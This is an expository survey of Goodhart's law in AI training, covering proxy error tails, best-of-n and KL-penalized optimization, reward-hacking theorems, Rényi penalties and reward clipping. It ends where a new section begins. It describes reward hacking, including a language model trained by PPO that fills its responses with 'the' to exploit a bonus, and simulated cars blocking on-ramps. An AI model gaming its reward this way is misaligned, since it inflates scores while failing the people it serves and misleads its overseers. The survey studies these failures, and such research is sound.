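# When optimizing an imperfect proxy does limited harm

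## Proxies, targets and what counts as a bounded loss

A proxy is a quantity that people measure and optimize in place of what they want, usually because what they want is hard to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and universities use citation counts as a proxy for good science. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train systems to raise a numerical score that only approximates what the developers want. The best-known warning about this practice is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, remarked that any pattern found in statistics tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it in 1997 (Majka and El-Mhamdi,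 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*). Most people now know it in Strathern's words, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

One argument for expecting disaster from advanced AI builds on this law. Human preferences are too complex for anyone to write down fully, so every AI system pursues an objective that is wrong somewhere. Some of the highest-scoring outcomes are ones the objective scores wrongly. An optimizer that seldom finds these outcomes when it is weak will find them reliably when it is strong, so enough optimization of any imperfect proxy ruins what people wanted. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) defend a version limited to sufficiently capable agents and fixed objectives that reward outcomes rather than actions. They grant that most recorded cases of reward hacking, in which an agent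 scores well by exploiting a loophole, have been benign, and that designers can typically repair the objective.

Knowing that a proxy is imperfect is not enough to tell how much will be lost by optimizing it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Kwa and Thomas, 2023) describes a mathematical objection to Goodhart's law in roughly the form above. If proxy and target follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, each extra unit of proxy score brings the same extra amount of target on average, however far the selection goes. Some of the selection is wasted on error, but stronger selection still improves the target. The paper also identifies other distributions in which the whole gain disappears. The size of the loss therefore depends on how often very large errors occur, whether proxy and target still move together among the top scorers, how accurate the proxy is where the optimizer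 ends up, what the proxy leaves out, and whether anyone is gaming it.

### Target, error and baseline

Let V be the target, meaning what people really want, and U the proxy. The error is X = U − V, so U = V + X. A response that is worth 3 and scores 5 has an error of 2. (Strathern's "target" is the number people aim at, which here is the proxy.) Any proxy can be written this way without assumptions, because X is defined by subtraction. We make an assumption when we treat X as, say, random noise unrelated to V. Kwa and Thomas make that assumption and concede that real cases violate it, because ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to judge.

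A policy is a rule, usually a probabilistic one, for choosing actions. A language model's policy gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt. The reference policy is the one optimization starts from, and the baseline is the average value of V under that policy. Optimization pressure is how far the search for high scores moves behaviour from the reference policy. The usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under the new policy than under the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

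Much of the evidence on AI proxies comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chat assistants. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each response a single score. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is the proxy. Its score always contains some error, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) lists insufficient data and human biases among the causes.

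Measuring the target in such a system means paying people for many judgments. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" reward model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy reward models, then scored the optimized responses. They call it overoptimization when the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

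### Three models of optimization

Proving anything about hard optimization requires a model of what optimization does. The simplest model sets a threshold t, discards every outcome whose proxy score U is below it, and keeps the rest in their original proportions. The average target value V among the remaining outcomes is then E[V | U ≥ t], and harder optimization means a higher t. Manheim and Garrabrant use this model for a regulator who permits only states above a cut-off, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that it could describe an agent that takes random acceptable actions. Optimization pressure can be measured by the KL divergence from the original distribution. If a fraction α of outcomes passes, each becomes 1/α times as likely, so the divergence is log(1/α), or about 4.6 nats for keeping the top 1%.

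Best-of-n sampling is a procedure that developers use in practice as well as a model. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. The standard figure for its pressure is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference policy follows from how responses rank by score. Let q be the share of the reference policy's responses that a given response outscores. For a single random draw, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with density 1. For the highest-scoring of n draws, its density is nqⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log(nqⁿ⁻¹) over these highest-scoring responses. Since log q averages −1/n for them, the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 nats for ten draws, 5.9 for a thousand and about 10 for sixty thousand.

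The derivation assumes that no response turns up twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound, and a close one only if each response is rare enough. For a model with two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can at most pick the better one every time, so its KL divergence from the original model never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Long passages of text rarely repeat, so the formula is usually a good approximation for language models.

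RLHF suggests the third model, reward maximization with a KL penalty. The policy π maximizes

E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the price of moving away from it. The solution has a closed form, which Beirami and colleagues also state: the probability of each response y is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β). Take two responses that start out equally likely and differ by one point of proxy score. At β = 1 the higher-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at β = 0.1 about 22,000 times. Harder optimization here means a smaller β. Real training runs may stop well short of this ideal solution, or reach high scores by another route.

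KL divergence works well for comparisons within any one of these methods but poorly for comparisons between them. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. They also point out that a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the target, while a tiny, well-chosen change can alter behaviour a great deal. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't prove that behaviour has changed little.

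### A scale of outcomes

As optimization pressure grows, the expected target value can change in several ways, and in the best case it rises without limit. Suppose the target V and the error X are independent and normal, with mean zero and equal spread. By symmetry, each contributes half of the proxy score U on average, so expected V rises by half a unit for every unit of U. With best-of-n, each additional draw adds less. The winner's expected V is 1.09 standard deviations above the baseline for ten draws, 1.77 for a hundred and 2.29 for a thousand. With some other error distributions, expected V also rises more slowly per unit of U as U increases.

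The target can also level off. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work through a case in which V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so choosing at random gives an average of 0.5, and the error X follows an exponential distribution. Exponential variables are memoryless, meaning that once one has passed some level, the amount by which it exceeds that level has the same distribution whatever the level was. Raising the threshold t beyond 1 therefore doesn't change the average V. That average stops at about 0.90 if the error averages 0.1, but at 0.58 if the error averages 1, which is not much better than choosing at random.

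Worse, the target may rise at first and then fall back to the baseline, so that the strongest optimization does no better than none, or it may fall below the baseline. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The target is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed. Cars trained on the proxy blocked the highway on-ramps, which let the highway traffic run freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Typical human driving scored −2,280 on the target, where higher is better, while the policy trained on the proxy scored −57,380.

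In the worst case, the target V falls without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example where the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of V. Extreme errors are most common where V is very negative, so increasingly strong selection for a high proxy value U leads to worse and worse outcomes.

That last case needs a target with no floor, but adding a floor doesn't solve the problem. In the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the true reward always lies between −1 and 1, so no loss can exceed 2, but −1 could still represent the end of civilization. A bound is informative only relative to a baseline. An employer who hires the top scorer on an aptitude test and gets a merely good worker has lost something compared with hiring the best applicant, but nothing compared with hiring at random. The second baseline is the relevant one for judging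 whether optimization leads to disaster. A loss is usefully bounded if the expected value of the target stays above that baseline, or only slightly below it, however hard the proxy is optimized.

### What "catastrophic" means

The word "catastrophic" can refer to several levels of loss on this scale. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for a return to the baseline, where the policy earns an enormous proxy score but the target is no better than under the base model. If the base model is a harmless chatbot, the loss is the wasted training, so a theorem about catastrophic Goodhart is not a claim about human extinction.

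Laidlaw and colleagues use the same threshold but require the target to fall below it. In their definition, a proxy must first correlate with the target across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces, which excludes proxies nobody would have chosen, such as −V. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less of the target than the reference policy did. They want an explicit threshold because mediocre results from an imperfect proxy hardly count as hacking, and they choose this one because a designer whose system falls below it would have done better to keep the reference policy.

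Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that a reference policy may itself be very good, so that falling below it need not leave anyone worse off than having no AI. They also object that a single threshold cannot separate a slight drop from a ruinous one. Their own starting point is the value attained if nobody deploys the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than that, and nobody would call it a catastrophe, so they add a second and much lower point, "orthogonal value". This is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In the building game Minecraft it would be a grid of random blocks where a city used to stand. Writing V⁰ for the no-agent value and V^⊥ for the orthogonal value, they call a performance V η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

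V ≤ ηV^⊥ + (1 − η)V⁰.

In their toy example, the no-agent value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that lowers the value to 3.9 has caused half of the loss between the two. The orthogonal value is still far above the worst case, which would require an agent that aims to cause harm. A developer deciding whether to train further has good reason to use the threshold of Laidlaw and colleagues, but the graded scale is better for judging claims about ruin.

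Other writers mean disaster in the ordinary sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses accidental catastrophes, including cases where a system carries out its assigned task effectively and causes what its designers sought to avoid. It warns against automatically blaming the objective, since the fault may lie in how the system learned or executed the task.

Majka and El-Mhamdi offer a set of grades, which they define by what happens as the threshold on U rises:

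- No Goodhart: proxy and target stay positively correlated among the survivors, and the expected target approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation among the survivors fades to zero, but the expected target still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the expected target stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the expected target goes to its minimum.

The benign grade sounds contradictory but is consistent, because correlation and average measure different things. Among the survivors of a severe cut, small differences in U may be almost unrelated to differences in V, even though the group's average V is very high. The grades also ignore the baseline. "Weak" covers both a target that stops just short of perfection and one that ends well below where it started. "Strong" can be mild in absolute terms. In the paper's own example, the target falls from an average of 1 towards its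 floor of 0, a total loss of one unit. A year earlier, El-Mhamdi and Hoang used the labels differently, with "weak" for a correlation near zero among the top scorers, "strong" for a negative one and "infinite" for unlimited harm.

| Expected target under ever harder optimization | Grade of Majka and El-Mhamdi | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Rises without limit | None or benign | |
| Rises ever more slowly | None or benign if it approaches the maximum, otherwise weak | |
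| Levels off above the baseline, short of the maximum | Weak | |
| Returns to the baseline | Weak | "Catastrophic Goodhart" (Kwa and colleagues) |
| Falls below the baseline | Weak, or strong if it goes to the minimum | "Reward hacking" (Laidlaw and colleagues) |
| Falls without limit | Strong | "Infinite" (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) |

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures by mechanism instead of by size. Their four variants come from Garrabrant's earlier essay, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017).

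In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the target. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably be a worse player than the best professional, who was 6 feet 3 inches tall at the time of the essay. In extremal Goodhart, the relation between proxy and target breaks down at extreme values. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

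Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the target but changing the proxy does not change the target. For example, someone who wants to be taller might take up basketball after noticing that good players are tall. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another party games the measure to serve its own goals, as when aspiring professional players lie about their height.

The variants often occur together, but a model needs different features to represent them. Regressional and extremal failures can arise from setting a threshold or taking the best of n, which only picks among outcomes that the reference policy already produces. A causal failure requires someone who acts on the world to change the measure, and an adversarial failure requires a second agent. The mechanism also does not determine the size of the loss. When the error is noise independent of the target, the failure is regressional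 by definition, but the outcome can range from a steady gain to a full return to the baseline, depending on how often the noise takes extreme values.

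## Random error independent of the target, and why its tails matter

Suppose the error X is independent of the target V. On a multiple-choice exam, for instance, lucky guesses might add as many marks to a weak student's score as to a strong one's. Selecting for a high proxy score U = V + X then selects partly for V and partly for luck. This is pure regressional Goodhart. Real errors usually depend on the target to some extent, which changes the conclusions, but the independent case isolates the damage that noise alone can do.

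### Normal error and the shrinkage formula

Let V and X both be normal with mean zero, and define

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Now split V into two parts, kU and the remainder V − kU. The covariance of the remainder with U is Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so knowing U gives no information about the remainder, and its average stays at zero. It follows that

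E[V | U = u] = ku.

If the means aren't zero, the same rule applies to the deviations of U and V from their means. The fraction k is the target's share of any gain in the proxy. People call the rule a shrinkage formula because it scales down the apparent gain. Gao and colleagues prove the rule and show that it also holds approximately when V is normal and X has any distribution that stays close to its mean. They conclude that if such noise were a proxy's only flaw, the target would rise whenever the proxy did.

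With equal variances, k is one half. The best of 1,000 draws has an average proxy score of 4.58, in units of V's standard deviation, and the target gains half of that, the 2.29 given earlier. Selecting on a perfect measure would have gained about 3.2. In general, selecting on the noisy measure gains a fraction √k of what selecting on a perfect one would, and √k is the correlation between proxy and target. Searching harder can make up the shortfall, but reaching 3.2 with this proxy takes about 250,000 draws instead of 1,000. Even if the error had nine times the variance of the target, the best of 1,000 would still be one standard deviation better, on average, than a random draw.

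The winner's score also overstates its true value. In the equal-variance example, the score is 4.58 and the true value is 2.29. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this gap the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their illustration, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. A decision maker has an unbiased estimate of each, with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, but the option is worth zero. The decision maker is disappointed but not harmed, because the other two options were also worth zero.

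Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which means multiplying each by its own k when the distributions are normal. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction changes the forecast but not the choice. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. An estimate of 3 with error variance 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with error variance 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6, so the option with the lower estimate has the higher expected value.

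### Compromises and single extremes

These reassuring results depend on how quickly a normal distribution thins out. Among values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are more than five above it. Height is roughly normal, so if two strangers have a combined height of 13 feet, both are probably tall. Many other quantities, such as wealth, have heavier tails. If two strangers have a combined wealth of 10 billion dollars, almost certainly one of them is a billionaire and the other isn't.

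A random variable X is heavy-tailed if P(X > t) · exp(ct) grows without limit as t increases, for every c > 0. Its extreme values, like those of wealth, become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. This matters for a proxy because it affects how V and X add up to a high score.

If the target V and the error X are independent standard normals, the probability density of a pair (V, X) is proportional to exp(−(V² + X²)/2). For a total of 8, the density is proportional to exp(−16) when V and X are both 4, and to exp(−32) when one is 8 and the other is 0. The even split is therefore about nine million times more likely, so options with a high total typically have a high V as well as a high X.

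*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* contrasts this with densities proportional to exp(−√|x|). A total of 100 split into 50 and 50 then has density proportional to exp(−14.1), while a split into 100 and 0 has density proportional to exp(−10), so the uneven split is about 60 times more likely. A high score therefore comes almost entirely from V or almost entirely from X. For densities of the form exp(−|x|ᶜ), even splits are the most likely when c is above 1, and lopsided splits are when c is below 1. At c = 1, both parts are exponential, and all ways of splitting a given total into two positive parts are equally likely.

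If V and X have identical heavy tails, a very high score usually comes from one extreme value, which is as likely to be V as X. Half of the very high scorers are therefore excellent, and the expected target still grows in proportion to the threshold. The problem arises when the error's tail is heavier than the target's. For example, if X has density proportional to exp(−√|x|) and each percentile of V is half the corresponding percentile of X, almost all very high scores are due to error.

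### Two theorems about thresholds

Kwa and colleagues formalize this picture in two theorems about an optimizer that keeps only outcomes with U above a threshold t. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

Their Theorem 5 gives conditions under which the whole gain disappears. The error must be subexponential, which means that for two independent copies X₁ and X₂ of the error,

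P(X₁ + X₂ > t) / P(X > t) → 2 as t → ∞.

The chance that at least one of two copies exceeds t is itself about 2P(X > t) when t is large. The condition therefore requires a large sum to come almost always from one large term. This is slightly stricter than being heavy-tailed, but the standard examples all qualify: power laws, the lognormal distribution, and tails like exp(−tᵃ) with a between 0 and 1. In addition, the target's tail must be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t, so that for some p > 1,

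tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0.

Under these conditions E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V], which is the baseline.

Selecting outcomes whose proxy value V + X exceeds a threshold t multiplies the probability of each target value v by P(X > t − v), up to a constant. When t is enormous and v is moderate, the tail of X is so flat that P(X > t − v) and P(X > t) are nearly equal, so selection barely changes the distribution of V over its ordinary range. Only outcomes with V close to t could still raise the average. Each contributes about t, so their relative probability must shrink faster than 1/t for their effect on the average to vanish.

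Theorem 6 covers the opposite case. If the error's tail satisfies

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0

and V has no upper limit, then E[V | U > t] → ∞. Normal errors meet this condition, and so do bounded ones. To see why the theorem holds, pick any level c. A candidate with V below c needs an error above t − c to pass, while a candidate with V above c + 1 needs only an error above t − c − 1. As t grows, that extra unit of luck becomes arbitrarily rare, so the threshold removes nearly everyone below c, wherever c lies. The tail of V plays no part in the argument.

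An exponential error, being memoryless, satisfies neither theorem. With a light enough target, it produces the plateau described earlier.

When both tails are heavy, the result depends on which is heavier and by how much. Suppose P(V > t) falls like 1/tᵃ and P(X > t) like 1/tᵇ. If a is smaller than b, the target has the heavier tail and accounts for almost all of the very high scores. If a is larger than b, outcomes with an extreme V make up a share of about 1/tᵃ⁻ᵇ of those scoring above t. Each contributes about t, so together they add about t¹⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾ to the average target value. This vanishes when a exceeds b by more than 1, as Theorem 5 requires. When the gap is smaller, a heavier-tailed error is not enough for failure. Almost every high score is due to error, but the expected target still grows without limit because V is so large in the rare exceptions. With a = 2.5 and b = 2, it grows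 like √t.

### A worked example

Let V be standard normal, and let X follow a power law with P(X > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1. For large t and moderate v,

P(X > t − v) = 1/(t − v)² ≈ (1/t²)(1 + 2v/t).

The threshold therefore multiplies the probability of each target value v by roughly 1 + 2v/t. The new average of V is E[V(1 + 2V/t)] = (2/t) · E[V²] = 2/t, which approaches zero as t increases.

An exact rule for any independent error lies behind this figure when V is standard normal. Fix the error at x. The outcomes that pass have V above t − x, and the integral of v times the normal density φ(v) from t − x upwards equals φ(t − x). Averaging φ(t − x) over all errors gives the probability density of U at t, so

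E[V | U > t] = (density of U at t) / P(U > t).

The right-hand side is the rate at which surviving candidates drop out as the threshold rises. With a normal error of variance 1, this rate grows like t/2, which agrees with the shrinkage formula. With an exponential error of mean 1, it approaches 1, so the expected target levels off at 1. With the power law, it is about 2/t. The expected target is high exactly when raising the threshold a little eliminates many candidates. Under a heavy-tailed error, almost all candidates that clear a very high threshold exceed it by a wide margin, so raising it a little further eliminates few of them.

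Numerical integration gives the whole course of the power-law example:

| Threshold on U | Share that passes | Average proxy score | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.3 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 8% | 7.4 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1% | 20 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 200 | 0.02 |

Mild selection works well, and keeping roughly the top sixth gives the best result. Stricter selection loses the gain while the proxy score keeps rising.

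The same pattern appears in best-of-n sampling. Kwa and colleagues drew V and X from various distributions, selected the draw with the highest total from up to 65,536, and repeated this 100 times for each setting. They gave V twice the standard deviation of X in almost all cases, so most of the ordinary variation in the proxy came from the target. With a normal error, V rose throughout. They also tried six combinations in which the error was lognormal or followed a Student t-distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has power-law tails. In five of them, V rose at first and began to decline somewhere between a hundred and a thousand draws. In the sixth, where V also had fairly heavy tails, the peak came much later. With an error from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, V never rose noticeably.

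When the target's standard deviation is twice the error's, the target and proxy have a correlation of 0.89. Most people would be happy with such a proxy, but the correlation is the same whether the error is normal or heavy-tailed.

### Weak and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out which tails lead to their weak form of Goodhart's law, where proxy and target are nearly uncorrelated among the top scorers, and which lead to their strong form, where the two are negatively correlated.

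When V and X are normal, Goodhart's law is weak, and the correlation between V and the proxy fades extremely slowly. With equal variances, it is 0.71 overall, 0.30 within the top 1% by proxy score, and 0.19 within the top one in a million. Meanwhile, the average of V rises from 1.9 standard deviations in the top 1% to 3.5 in the top one in a million.

The strong form arises when V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. For such an error, the expected excess over any level is proportional to that level. A candidate with low V needs a larger error to pass the threshold, so when it does pass, it exceeds the threshold by more on average. Among the candidates that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher proxy scores. As the threshold rises, the expected V first increases, then drops sharply and returns to 0.5, the value for a random choice. The strong form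 is harmful only compared with lighter selection, since the expected V never ends up below 0.5.

From this case they derive a rule of thumb. If the correlation between proxy and target is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 would allow selecting only about the top 49%, and a correlation of 0.99 the top 14%. Safely keeping the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995, which few real measures approach. But the rule assumes a bounded target, so only the error can produce extreme scores. When they gave the target a power law too, with a lighter tail than the error's, the target's average value began to decline only when selection reached about the top one in four million. At the low noise level they used, the rule would have predicted a decline from near the top one in 250.

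Their theorem for two power laws also needs a correction. It gives a negative correlation among the top scorers whenever the error has the heavier tail, but a constant they describe as positive is negative when the two exponents differ by less than 1, and the correlation is then positive. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the target keeps growing when its tail is only slightly lighter than the error's.

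In a stranger numerical result, with a lognormal error and a target between 0 and 1, they found that the expected target seemed to rise, fall, and then rise again to a new high. They warn that the computation may be unreliable and that the effect may not appear for smaller errors. Even if the second rise is real, it can't last. The lognormal distribution is subexponential and a bounded target has no tail, so Theorem 5 implies that the expected target eventually returns to 0.5.

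### Why independent error cannot push the target below the baseline

A short argument shows that a return to the baseline is the worst that independent error can do on average. Fix the error at some value x. An outcome then passes if V > t − x. Because V and X are independent, fixing X leaves the distribution of V unchanged, and removing the lowest values from a distribution cannot lower its average. So E[V | U > t, X = x] ≥ E[V] for every x that allows an outcome to pass. Averaging over the errors of all the outcomes that pass gives

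E[V | U > t] ≥ E[V].

This result does not depend on the tails of V and X. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* poses the threshold case as an exercise, but the reasoning extends to best-of-n sampling and the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Each method multiplies the probability of an outcome by a factor that never decreases as U increases. For a fixed error, such a factor can only shift probability from lower to higher values of V.

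The floor is guaranteed only when the error is independent of the target, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of unlimited harm relies on an error that depends on the target. The floor also applies only to the average, so a single selected outcome can be worse than a typical random one, just as a single random draw can.

A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to its title, arguing that ending up with no improvement isn't very bad because "it's where we started from!" The reader added that an AI company might even take the theorems as proof that optimization does no harm in the worst case. Kwa and Thomas replied that they had modelled the name on "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network that loses one skill while learning another. They agreed that independence rules out results below the baseline, and they considered extremal Goodhart the more important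 problem. But they questioned whether the baseline is always safe, because a superintelligent system acting randomly might leave the world in a random state, whereas a chatbot acting randomly does little damage.

The objection is right about the theorems. In their worst case, the optimized policy is as safe as the reference policy and no safer, so an argument that optimization makes a harmless model catastrophic must rely on some other kind of error.

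The remaining risks are more ordinary ones, wasted search and false confidence. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 3 to 100 takes much more search and loses a real gain of 0.84. The average proxy score rises from about 5 to 200, so anyone watching only the proxy would report a large improvement. If the noise were normally distributed, the shrinkage formula could correct the reported gain by a constant factor. Here, only about one ten-thousandth of the apparent gain is real, and that fraction keeps falling as the threshold rises. A team that believed the score might give the system more responsibility than its true performance justifies.

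### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers use the KL penalty in RLHF to keep the optimized model close to one that behaves acceptably, so that errors in the reward do limited harm. Kwa and colleagues show that when the proxy score is heavy-tailed, keeping the models close does not limit the average proxy score. According to their Theorem 1, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily large mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

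The construction is simple. Choose a far-off level t, raise the total probability of values above t to c/t, and scale down everything else to compensate. The values above t add at least c to the mean. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)).

Heavy tails are those for which this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases.

Under the power law 1/t², a value above one million has a probability of 10⁻¹². Raising this probability to 10⁻⁵ lifts the mean by about 20 and adds only 0.00015 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, compared with 1.4 nats for picking the best of ten samples. Raising the probability of a value above one billion to 10⁻⁶ lifts the mean by about 2,000 and adds only 0.00003 nats. This second policy behaves like the reference policy except that about one response in a million scores above one billion.

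If a distribution is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean, and the largest possible increase in the mean goes to zero as the limit does (Theorem 2). For a standard normal distribution, a divergence of d nats can raise the mean by at most √(2d), so 0.00015 nats can raise it by less than 0.02.

Both theorems concern distributions of numbers, but a language model chooses text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Theorem 3 extends them to language models. Adding a token changes the text in a fully predictable way, and the reward depends only on the finished response. A policy can therefore reproduce any reweighting of complete responses with no greater KL divergence, measured token by token. This wouldn't hold for an agent in a random environment, which can't simply choose its outcomes.

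None of these three theorems requires the error to be independent of the target. Together, they imply that if the proxy has a heavy tail and the target a light one, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and almost no gain in V. Theorem 2 applied to −V shows that a tiny divergence also cannot make V much worse if severe failures are exponentially rare under the reference policy. But if the failures have a heavy tail, Theorem 1 applies to −V, and a policy can do arbitrarily large harm on average with near-zero KL divergence.

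Theorem 4 covers independent errors under a KL penalty. If V and X are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the expected target under the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty β goes to zero. The optimal policy multiplies probabilities by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, this reweights V exactly as if the error didn't exist, and the error only adds KL divergence. The argument works for every β if the tail of X is thinner than any exponential. If the error is exactly exponential, the average of exp(X/β) becomes infinite once β is small enough, and no optimal policy exists.

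The results for heavy tails show that bad policies with low divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that in an ordinary run with a fixed penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both grow without limit, and that V might then grow too. They are more worried about runs that hold the divergence near a set value, as some developers do. In their informal model, a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the score is large, the most efficient way to raise it is to make exploits more extreme and let quality slip.

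To see whether training could produce this, they trained a language model with 1 billion parameters using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The target was a reward model's score, and the proxy was that score plus a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its responses consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can find such policies under a KL penalty, but the bonus was artificial and very easy to exploit. The experiment did not test whether learned reward models have heavy tails on their own.

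A different penalty avoids the loophole. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which for any order α > 1 is

D_α(π‖π₀) = log E_π₀[(π/π₀)ᵅ] / (α − 1).

Rényi divergence raises the probability ratio to the power α, so it becomes large when a policy makes a very rare response merely rare. At α = 2, the policy that gives values above one million a probability of 10⁻⁵ has a Rényi divergence of about 4.6 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.00015. Under a Rényi limit, the best policy also favours high scores more gently than under a KL limit. For α = 2, it drops every response that scores below a threshold and weights the others in proportion to how far their scores exceed it, whereas under a KL limit the weights grow exponentially with the score.

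Zhang and colleagues prove that such a limit keeps the expected proxy reward finite for errors with tails like exp(−tᵃ), including the heavy ones with a below 1. Power laws have heavier tails than any of these, but the same approach works for them if the order is high enough (above 2 for the tail 1/t²). They also prove that the proxy reward of best-of-n sampling grows only like a power of log n, and conclude that the method avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. That conclusion covers only the inflation of the proxy, and in simulations by Kwa and colleagues, the target value under best-of-n sampling fell back towards the baseline.

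The protection also limits improvement. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that when α = 2, the new policy can't make any outcome exponentially likelier than it was under the reference policy, so the method will probably help only if the reference policy is already capable. Guarantees for KL penalties still tend to assume that the error isn't heavy-tailed. For example, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) bounds the losses of a learner with an imperfect model of the reward, but only under light-tailed noise, and leaves heavy tails to future work.

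### Clipping the reward

The simplest remedy is to cap the reward. This removes the tail, so no policy can get a very high average from a few extreme responses. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented the result of their PPO experiment.

Even with a cap, the remaining errors can do harm. If every score above L counts as L, all responses scoring at or above L tie. In the limit of hard optimization, the optimizer picks among them in their original proportions, and the expected target is E[V | U ≥ L]. A cap therefore works like a fixed threshold at L. In the worked example, a cap at 3 would hold the expected target at 0.84 however hard anyone optimized, while a cap at 100 would leave it at 0.02. To choose a cap, the designer needs some idea of where the proxy stops being informative, which can't be determined from the proxy scores alone.

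It also matters whether the designer caps the reward for each response or the policy's average reward. Suppose the designer applies a bounded function to the average and subtracts a KL penalty. A rare, extremely high score can still raise the average enough to bring the bounded function close to its maximum, while adding almost no KL divergence. After that, the objective can improve only if the divergence shrinks further. Kwa and colleagues find that every near-optimal policy therefore has a target value close to the baseline.

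Clipping also distorts the objective when the target itself has a heavy tail, as financial returns do. A trading agent with a clipped reward has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one, or a good trade from an extraordinary one. Clipping removes part of the original error but adds a new error that is largest when the most is at stake. It may do little harm when the scored quantity only stands in for something else. Researchers who train agents on Atari video games, for example, routinely clip each change in the score to between −1 and 1.

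## Whether the correlation survives selection

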